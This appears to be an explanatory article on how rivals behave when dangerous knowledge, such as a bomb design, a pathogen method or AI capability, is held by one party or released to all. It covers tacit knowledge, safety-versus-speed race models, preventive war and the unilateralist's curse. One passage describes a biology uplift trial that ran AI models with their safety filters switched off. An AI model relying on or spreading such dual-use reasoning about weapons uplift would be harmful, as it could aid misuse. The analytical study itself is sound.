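# Races over dangerous knowledge: one holder compared with everyone at once

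## Who learns what, and when

Dangerous knowledge lets whoever has it do great harm, such as how to make a weapon, alter a germ or break into a computer network. How rivals behave depends on how destructive the knowledge is, but also on who has it, who knows that they have it, and whether everyone else got it at the same time. The subject draws on game theory, the history of weapons and long-running arguments about what scientists and software companies should publish.

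A laboratory might discover by accident how to build a cheap device that can destroy a city. If nobody else knows, the staff can lock the notes away, warn a government or start building the device, and their main worry is that the design will leak or that someone else will discover it. If everyone in the world learns the design at the same time, nobody can keep it secret, and every government has to assume that its enemies have it too.

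*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how dangerous knowledge could spread from one person to many. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom imagines that a bomb had then needed only glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard wants the colleagues most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing, but few will do so without a reason, and giving the reason would reveal the idea. Suppose he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics. Students forced out of their departments speculate about the cause, and a few work it out. One of them tells a friend, another publishes in protest, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The scenario shows that one person's exclusive knowledge is temporary and that trying to protect it can make it spread sooner. It proves little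 about devices that are harder to build, because Bostrom chose an extremely easy one.

### Three situations

A *sole holder* is the only party with a dangerous capability, and knows or believes that it is the only one. *Separate secret holders* are two or more parties that each have the capability without knowing whether the others do. A *general release* is an event that gives every interested party the same dangerous knowledge at about the same time. A broadcast, a published paper or a downloadable file can do this. Each additional holder adds to the chance that somebody acts, but what the holders believe about each other also matters.

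A party's beliefs about its rivals can be badly wrong. In October 1941, President Roosevelt initially approved large-scale American work on an atomic bomb, assuming that Nazi Germany would do the same. Michael Aaron Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Germany decided against a comparable project at roughly that time. The Americans thought they were in a race, but in Dennis's words "only one party was actually running". Neither country had a bomb yet, but the example shows why an outsider's count of who has what is a poor guide to how the parties will act.

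Real cases mix the three situations, and which one applies depends on the piece of knowledge in question. After August 1945 the whole world knew that an atomic bomb worked, but only the United States had built one. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it inside the American project, and the American government did not know this.

### What "public" can mean

At least three different things can become public: that the capability is possible, how to achieve it, and how far each rival has got.

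In June 1945, the *Franck Report*, written by scientists on the American bomb project, urged the Secretary of War to consider demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before any use against Japan. The scientists believed that British, French, German and Russian physicists already understood the fundamental facts but lacked the engineering and "definite knowledge that the 'thing does work.'" They argued that governments relying on guesswork would be reluctant to enter an arms race, so keeping quiet might buy time. They also acknowledged that if other nations already had some inkling of American progress, delay would gain nothing and would breed mistrust.

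Knowing that something can be done helps an imitator a good deal. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists tried to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the physicists said their advantages over the wartime designers included the large open literature that had grown up since 1945 and the knowledge that a bomb could be built.

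Each kind of knowledge can also spread without the others. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible but revealed very little about how to build one. France's first nuclear test, in 1960, showed how far France had got without helping other countries to follow. By 1940, physicists in several countries shared the basic science of fission, while their governments did not know about each other's projects.

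Knowledge of a dangerous method can be disclosed in parts. A committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, forwarded Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), a plan to place atomic energy under an international body. The committee expected the United States to disclose what it knew in stages: first enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work, then most of the remaining science, then industrial know-how, and finally how to build the bomb. How much a disclosure helps depends on what the recipient already has. The committee estimated that the first stage might save as much as a year for a well-equipped nation that could otherwise arm itself within five years, but would make no appreciable difference to a nation working much more slowly.

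In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the general term *information hazard* for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A detailed blueprint is a data hazard. A general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, is an idea hazard because a suitably prepared developer may need nothing more. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which pointing to one promising line of attack, even one already in print, spares an adversary the work of searching through the others. Clumsy censorship can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

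### Why knowing is not yet having

The Livermore physicists produced a workable design on paper, and never had to build it. A veteran designer told them that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the one at Hiroshima. According to the project's appendix on costs, a typical plant for producing the nuclear material would cost $60 million in 1960s dollars, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design had taken a handful of physicists about three years of part-time work. Not everyone could have done even that, because the laboratory placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

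A *chokepoint* is a scarce input that someone can control and that knowledge alone does not supply. Enriched uranium and plutonium are examples, as are the most advanced computer chips. If Bostrom's device of glass and wire had been real, there would have been no meaningful chokepoint, which is the main reason the story is frightening.

Skill is a different obstacle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that a person can put into words or symbols, and therefore copy and send (*Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). *Tacit knowledge* is the practical skill that people acquire by doing and that a written description does not convey. Physicists have underrated it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because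 designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

Dennis gives further examples. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere still struggled unless they hired one of Lawrence's students. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but needed four years to create the industry that could use them. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had every written secret of Los Alamos, yet their first two tests fizzled. The Livermore case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the designers were also trying out unfamiliar designs and materials. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a weapons programme, but causes more early failures, raises the cost and slows the work. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over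 time. The standard laboratory method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine for it.

Biology offers the most direct test of how much a beginner can do with written knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless substitute. Everyone had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the day, with the safety filters on dangerous topics switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. For the question of general release, the combined total of nine matters more than the comparison between the groups, because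 all 153 participants had the open literature, the equipment and unlimited attempts.

That figure is limited evidence. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, and people in the AI group did tend to get further through the steps. The participants also worked alone and untrained, whereas staff in a government programme would probably have training and colleagues. The models date from mid-2025. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a later analysis which found that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus, and which contends that the barrier of tacit knowledge is overrated. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* similarly argues that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier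 create a false sense of security. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues the opposite, that assessments overrate explicit knowledge and neglect the difficulty of joining many stages of work into a functioning programme.

Accurate instructions are evidence that a recipe is correct, but the dispute is over what happens when somebody tries to follow it. Cheaper tests do not settle this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices drew up plans with a model's help, and acknowledges that the trial does not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. It seems safest to treat tacit knowledge in biology as a real barrier that is getting lower at an unknown rate.

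A general release gives everyone the recipe but leaves their resources unequal. A state with reactors, trained engineers and money can start the same day, while a poor state may need a decade and a lone enthusiast may never succeed. Where the ingredients are cheap and the skill is common, those with fewer resources catch up quickly.

### Games and common knowledge

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the parties, and a game can have several.

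Suppose two states have both read the design and each must decide whether to build the device without seeing the other's decision. On an invented scale, each values the outcome at 4 if neither builds, 3 if it alone builds, 2 if both build and 0 if only the rival builds. A state gains nothing by building if its rival holds back, because 3 is less than 4, or by holding back if its rival builds, because 0 is less than 2. There are therefore two equilibria, one where neither builds and one where both do, and which one the states end up in depends on what they expect of each other. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. If being the only builder were worth 5 instead of 3, building would be the better choice whatever the rival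 did, and mutual trust would no longer help.

Expectations of this sort depend on *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses a picnic to show how this differs from everyone simply knowing the fact. Two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so each knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this fact and says that a bell will ring repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first bell, neither moves. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped at once on seeing a clean face, so their own face must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second bell. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement, even though both already knew the fact the cook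 announced.

Suppose spies from ten governments each steal the design on the same night. Each government then holds the secret separately and may think it is the only one. If someone later posts the design in public, none of them learns anything new about the device, but each learns that it has nine possible competitors who are also thinking about it. That may hurry them into building. It also makes negotiation possible, because a government can now raise the subject without revealing a secret. The posting makes the method common knowledge but doesn't reveal how far any government has got in building the device.

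### Forms of restraint

A restraint mechanism is anything that keeps a party able to build or use a dangerous capability from doing so. Seven kinds recur in the history of weapons, pathogens and software:

- A holder's own caution is a decision not to build, use or pass on the capability, taken for moral reasons or out of prudence.
- Secrecy keeps the possibility, the method or both from people who might act on them.
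- Deterrence is restraint produced by the expectation of retaliation.
- Pacts and professional norms are promises between rivals, or customs within a trade such as an agreement among scientists not to publish, which rest on reputation and trust.
- Treaties with inspection add outsiders who have the right to check whether the parties are keeping their word.
- Control of a chokepoint denies people who know the method some scarce thing that they need in order to use it.
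- A head start for defenders means that those who can repair a weakness or prepare a remedy hear of the danger before everyone else does.

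## What a lead does to a race

A *lead* is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next party, in time or capability. A sole holder has a large lead, which a general release may remove in a day. That could calm everyone, since nobody is left in another's power, or make everyone reckless, since anybody might now win. Mathematical models of such races, built by economists and political scientists, can produce either result.

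### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model. It describes a race to build the first powerful AI, but it fits any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first. Each team has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner then switches on what it has built, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

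Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus *enmity*, which is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities exactly. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without being overtaken. Its best level of safety is the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the lead is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. To draw level, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, and winning that way would be worth 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × 0.5, which is also 0.05, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the laggard could have won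 with a safety of almost 0.15, and would have done so because letting the leader win would have been worth only 0.06.

| Lead (enmity 0.9) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

With no lead, each team cuts precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any. This result depends on the assumption that even the slightest advantage in performance is certain to win the race.

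Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption by adding *decisiveness*, which is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If the two states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂ and decisiveness is *m*, the first state wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)). A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Decisiveness is lower early on, when nobody knows which approach will work and luck matters most. It is higher near the end of a project, or when the new technology is a variation on an old one.

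Luck makes a tie much less dangerous. Solving their equations for two equal states gives a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, equal states take full precautions when decisiveness is 2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at a decisiveness of 6 and 0.11 at 20, and approaches zero only as luck disappears. Nobody has a good way of measuring decisiveness in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using participants' confidence about the pace of research, which is a rough guide at best.

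### What rivals know about each other

Both models compare three situations. With *no information*, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With *public information*, every team knows every team's capability.

"Public information" here means that the parties know how strong their rivals are, not that they have the capability itself, as they would after a general release.

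A race is safer when teams have no information about capabilities than when they have private or public information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. With two teams, maximum enmity and a range from 0 to 2, their formulas give a disaster probability of zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. Private information can also be riskier than public information. With an enmity of 0.5 and a range from 0 to 0.5, the probabilities are 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

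When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts corners because it assumes it is probably behind. The worst outcomes happen only when the winner is weak, which in this model means that every team is weak. When capabilities are public, close races are dangerous however strong the teams are. If capabilities vary widely, a close race between two teams is more likely than both teams being weak, so public information is riskier.

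Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisiveness can reverse this. In an example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information is riskier when decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. When luck begins to matter, states that know they are nearly equal soon stop cutting corners, because giving up a little safety no longer improves their chance of winning much. States that cannot see their rivals' capabilities adjust more slowly, because the typical gap between winner and loser is wider in their case and a little more luck hardly changes their odds.

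The figure of 6 is specific to that example, and the difference can be very small. With the same enmity and range but no luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and could not check, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, in the same month as the boast, was a public demonstration. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority until then, but the United States now hurried and launched its own satellite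 in January 1958.

The missile case is of limited help here. The United States learned in 1961 that it was not behind, but it went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind cannot explain most of the build-up. Making more missiles of a known type is also different from racing to invent something.

### When a release closes the gap

Capability in these models includes more than knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues think of it as the product of things like national income and military spending. Releasing knowledge to everyone therefore eliminates the lead only if the lead consisted entirely of knowledge.

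Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.9, of which 0.5 is knowledge and 0.4 is industrial capacity. Releasing the knowledge cuts the lead to 0.4. With an enmity of 0.9 and no luck, the leader's safety then falls from 1 to 0.44. A chokepoint therefore preserves some caution, but the leader is still much less careful than before.

A release comes closest to removing the lead when it is a release of software, because anyone who steals the code of a cyberweapon has the weapon, without the construction that a stolen missile design would still require. Once everyone has the finished product, the race to finish it is over. The parties may then race to use it first or to develop whatever comes next, but their old lead is a poor guide to who is ahead in those races.

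A release may also increase the number of parties whose mistakes matter. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too, and both states became less careful. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and it can do less to protect itself because the other state's tests could also cause a disaster.

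Closing the gap can sometimes make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) studies states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state may hold back, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can. The risk of disaster is greatest when a state deploys something at the limit of its understanding, and disappears once it has mastered the technology. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back, but one that is hostile and fairly capable gambles because it expects to lose otherwise. If it then catches up, it no longer needs to gamble and the risk falls.

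Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners level with each other have little reason to risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly too far back to win honestly is the most tempted to take a short cut.

This result differs from the table above because the two models make different assumptions. In the earlier model, a team that catches up has the same poor trade-off between speed and safety as before. In this one, catching up means understanding the technology better, and there is time to use that understanding. A release would therefore be less dangerous if it taught people how to handle the technology as well as how to make it work. Even then, lessons about safety can backfire, because making the technology somewhat safer could persuade states to use it. In one example with low enmity, two states always deploy the most powerful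 version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. When the chance is above about 20%, both can hold back for as long as one of them is ahead.

### Knowing when to stop

Rivals can often watch each other and decide to stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who head the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask why firms that would all like to stop might carry on.

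In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed. Either can stop at any time but cannot start again. Moving the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, while standing still carries no risk. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. At every moment, each firm compares how fast further development would increase its profit, as a share of its current profit, with how fast it would add to the risk of disaster.

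If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. The upper limit is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed the rival was about to stop.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a firm with technology *a*, facing a rival with technology *b*, earns a share (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a* + *b*) of a fixed-size market, and each unit of progress adds 0.05 to the accumulated hazard.

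- If the rival stays at zero, the proportional gain from going further is 1/((1 + *a*)(2 + *a*)). This falls to 0.05 when *a* is 3, so the monopolist stops there. The chance of a disaster on the way is 1 − exp(−0.15), or about 14%.
- If the firms are level, the proportional gain is 1/(2(1 + *a*)), which does not fall to 0.05 until *a* is 9. Rivals therefore stop at 9 at the latest, and the chance of a disaster by then is 1 − exp(−0.45), or about 36%.

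Two firms that both go to 9 gain nothing, since each still has half the market, as it did at zero. But neither wants to stop early alone, because if one stopped at 3, the other would continue to about 6.2 and take 64% of the market. Only at 9 can a firm stop and be sure that its rival, seeing this, will want to stop immediately too.

A sole holder that is confident it has no competitor is in much the same situation as the monopolist. Releasing the knowledge to everyone removes its lead and so moves the parties towards the higher limit. A holder that suspects a secret competitor may already behave like a rival, in which case the release changes less.

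If news travels slowly, a firm that stops faces a period in which its rival keeps gaining on it and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, one equilibrium is for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain, though there are also equilibria in which they stop. If news travels faster and some further conditions on profits and risk hold, the firms always stop, but on average they overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

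Endless racing may be possible only if the delay is very long. With the values in Fudenberg and Koh's diagrams, the delay has to average more than 15 units of time, even though a disaster would arrive after one unit on average. The firms in that example care a great deal about a safe future, so even a small chance that the rival will hear in time makes stopping worthwhile.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be irrational and never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop together or race forever. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. With the same values and an average delay of two units, trust is low when a firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, and high when it thinks the chance is above about 17%. These thresholds are surprisingly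 low, again because the disaster in the example is so close and the safe future so valuable, and firms would need more trust if the danger were milder.

Faster news about a rival can make it harder for two firms to stop. When trust is limited, both may be willing to stop at the same moment because neither expects to learn soon what the other has done. If news speeds up, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the agreement then fails, and the firms can stop only if news becomes much faster still.

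Two of their assumptions matter particularly for a general release. The first is that stopping is permanent. If a firm can start again, the upper limit no longer holds, and the threat to resume can support either earlier restraint or a longer race. The second is that danger ends when development ends, but a published method or a downloaded file may remain dangerous whatever anyone does next. They show that in that case a firm's decision depends on how much danger further progress would add, and a high but constant risk does not stop the race. A higher background risk can even prolong it, since firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

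### Progress that rivals cannot see

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the most advanced technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, which means moving no faster than safety research does. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when the danger is high. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so the firms can end up racing even though they would all prefer to pace.

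If a new technology stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time before it goes on sale, a firm that breaks the understanding can race in secret during that time. By the time its rival finds out, it has a lead the rival cannot close. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore works only if the hidden period is short enough.

How short the hidden period must be for pacing to survive depends heavily on the danger. This example uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's figures, with safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, but simplifies the hazard to a constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a hidden period of up to about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to advance by one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain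 by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models.

Releasing the knowledge to everyone does not solve this problem, because two parties that start level can be far apart by the time either shows anything.

### Attacking before the leader finishes

A lead can endanger the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work, note that a state may attack a rival whose technology is about to shift the balance of power, because the rival cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is strong.

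Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose, so fighting now is worth 40 to either. One of them is about to finish a weapon that would raise its chance of victory to 90%. Fighting would then be worth 80 to it, and it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 20. The rival can foresee this, and does better by attacking now. Both would prefer a deal in which the rising state later gave its rival 45, but nothing would make the rising state keep its word. It might avoid the attack by handing over something valuable immediately, if it had anything suitable.

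Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that states choose whether to arm. If a rival could see a weapons programme and would gain by attacking, the threat of attack may be enough to keep a state from starting one. War becomes more likely when a state could arm in secret, because its rival may then attack on a suspicion that may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which the estimated time until a weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does.

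Releasing the knowledge to everyone removes the motive for attack if both sides can then build at the same speed, because the odds of victory stay even. Where resources are unequal, release may create new motives. A country with idle reactors and trained engineers could be months from a weapon while its neighbour is years away. The former sole holder also has a reason to attack soon, before its advantage disappears.

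A release also changes what an attack can achieve. Before a release, destroying one laboratory and its records might set everyone back. Afterwards, an attacker can still destroy plants and equipment, but the knowledge is everywhere, so the attack only delays rivals and may have to be repeated in several countries. Restraining a rival by threatening an attack requires a physical target. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals for keeping the United States and China from racing on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such threats depend on computing power remaining scarce and easy to find.

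### Buying restraint

A leader can also bargain with a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops trying to reach the most powerful technology. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that renounce nuclear weapons.

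In the model, two states do research, and whichever first crosses an unknown threshold gains a lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it passes an older one to the other state, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the terms, both return to racing.

The size of the gap often decides whether the bargain holds. In the example that Stafford and Trager plot, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Under the different assumption that early discoveries are worth little by themselves, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being offered anything.

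Paying a laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard can take one large payment and then resume the race. Regular payments fail because the leader keeps pulling ahead until it no longer needs to pay, and the laggard foresees this and refuses the offer. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, and that threat gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. *The IAEA Solution* also shows that such deals can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

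The nuclear treaty gives the idea some support. Around 40 countries have the ability to make nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from civilian assistance, since some of those countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Critics of the treaty argue that the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

A general release can ruin such a bargain in two ways. It gives away what the leader was going to trade, and it may bring the laggard so close that no offer is good enough. But the leader may have other things to offer. The treaty offers reactors and technical help, which would still be worth something if a bomb design were published. A country that controls a chokepoint can offer access to it even if the knowledge is public.

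### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the hazard for any of these technologies. The payoffs in the models are assumptions, and some conclusions depend on them, as the disagreement over close races shows. Most of the models also assume that a disaster harms everyone equally and that no party would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The first assumption might not hold for an attacker with a vaccine, and the second might not hold for a government facing conquest. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which Fudenberg and Koh cite, adds market structure to races in which each developer decides only once.

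Emery-Xu and colleagues assume both states are in the race. They acknowledge that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme, which their model cannot explain.

The models also generally assume that the parties agree about the danger. In the shared-market illustration, two firms that believed the hazard was 0.01 per unit would be willing to continue to 49 instead of 9. If the true figure were 0.05, their chance of causing a disaster on the way would be about 91%. With more parties, it is more likely that one of them is this optimistic, which is the basis of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

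Most of these results are for two players. Armstrong and colleagues model any number of teams, and find that extra teams always increase the risk when capabilities are public. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the probability of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capabilities vary widely, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that has skimped on safety.

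## What changes when many hold the same capability

In a race, most of the danger comes from whoever finishes first. Once many parties have the capability, any of them can do the damage, and one misuse may be enough. If each of *N* holders independently has a probability *p* of misusing the capability in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Holders, each 1% likely to misuse the capability | Chance of at least one misuse |
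|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The risk of misuse grows with time as it does with the number of holders. If ten holders are each 1% likely to misuse the capability in any year, the chance of at least one misuse within ten years is 63%. For 100 holders together to pose the same risk as one holder at 1%, each would need a risk of about 0.01%. *N* is the number of parties who can act, so a chokepoint can keep it small even after everyone has read the method.

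Independence means one holder's decision is no guide to another's, but holders often share a judgement about the capability or react to the same crisis. If they thought so alike that either all or none misused it, the risk would stay at 1% however many there were. In a milder case, half of all years are calm, with each holder 0.1% likely to misuse the capability, and half are tense, with each 1.9% likely. The average is still 1%, but the yearly chance that at least one of 100 holders misuses it falls from 63% to 47%. The expected number of misuses is still one a year, so several are more likely to happen together, which is worse if a country could survive one attack but not five.

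Holders' fear of one another can also raise the average chance that a holder misuses the capability. If it raised that chance from 1% to 5% for each of ten holders, the chance of at least one misuse would rise from 9.6% to 40%.

### The most optimistic party decides

Misuse does not require bad intentions. When any one of many well-meaning parties can do something harmful alone, it tends to happen because the most optimistic one decides. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries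 build the bomb, but thought undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk.

In the model, an act has a true value, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Each party's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single party then has a 16% chance of acting by mistake. The chance that at least one party acts is 58% with five parties and 97% with twenty.

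No party in this example is biased, and the average of their estimates is probably close to the truth. But the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest of twenty is usually much too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else put the value lower.

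When several holders separately keep the same secret, any one of them may publish it. Publication cannot be undone, so the holder who most favors openness decides for all of them, and the capability may become available to everyone. The same problem then applies to using the capability, since the holder most willing to use it decides for the rest.

### Letting the group decide

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which a party that could act alone should become reluctant enough to cancel out the curse. It could do so by sharing evidence with the others, allowing for its own likely over-optimism, or leaving the decision to the group. The table applies several rules to five parties with the same random errors as before.

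| Rule | Chance of acting if the true value is −1 | Chance of acting if it is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each party acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One party, picked arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The parties act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the effect of group size. Voting and averaging also cancel individual errors, but only if the errors differ. If all five had misread the evidence in the same way, every rule in the table would give a 16% chance of the harmful act.

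Parties that cannot communicate can require a higher estimate of an act's value before acting. Each should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where the true values of possible acts are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. With four parties and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful act from 50% to 9%. With a true value of +1, the chance that somebody acts falls only from over 99.9% to 94%.

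That correction depends on how many others could act, which secret holders usually don't know. They may also be unable to find one another, and sharing their evidence may spread the knowledge they are worried about. A general release makes consultation easier, but too late to inform the decision about publishing.

Deferring to a group has costs too. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. He would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials who could read them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession as evidence against the principle of deferring to the group.

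Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Both replies are hard to test, but the historical record is a poor guide to the most destructive capabilities because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

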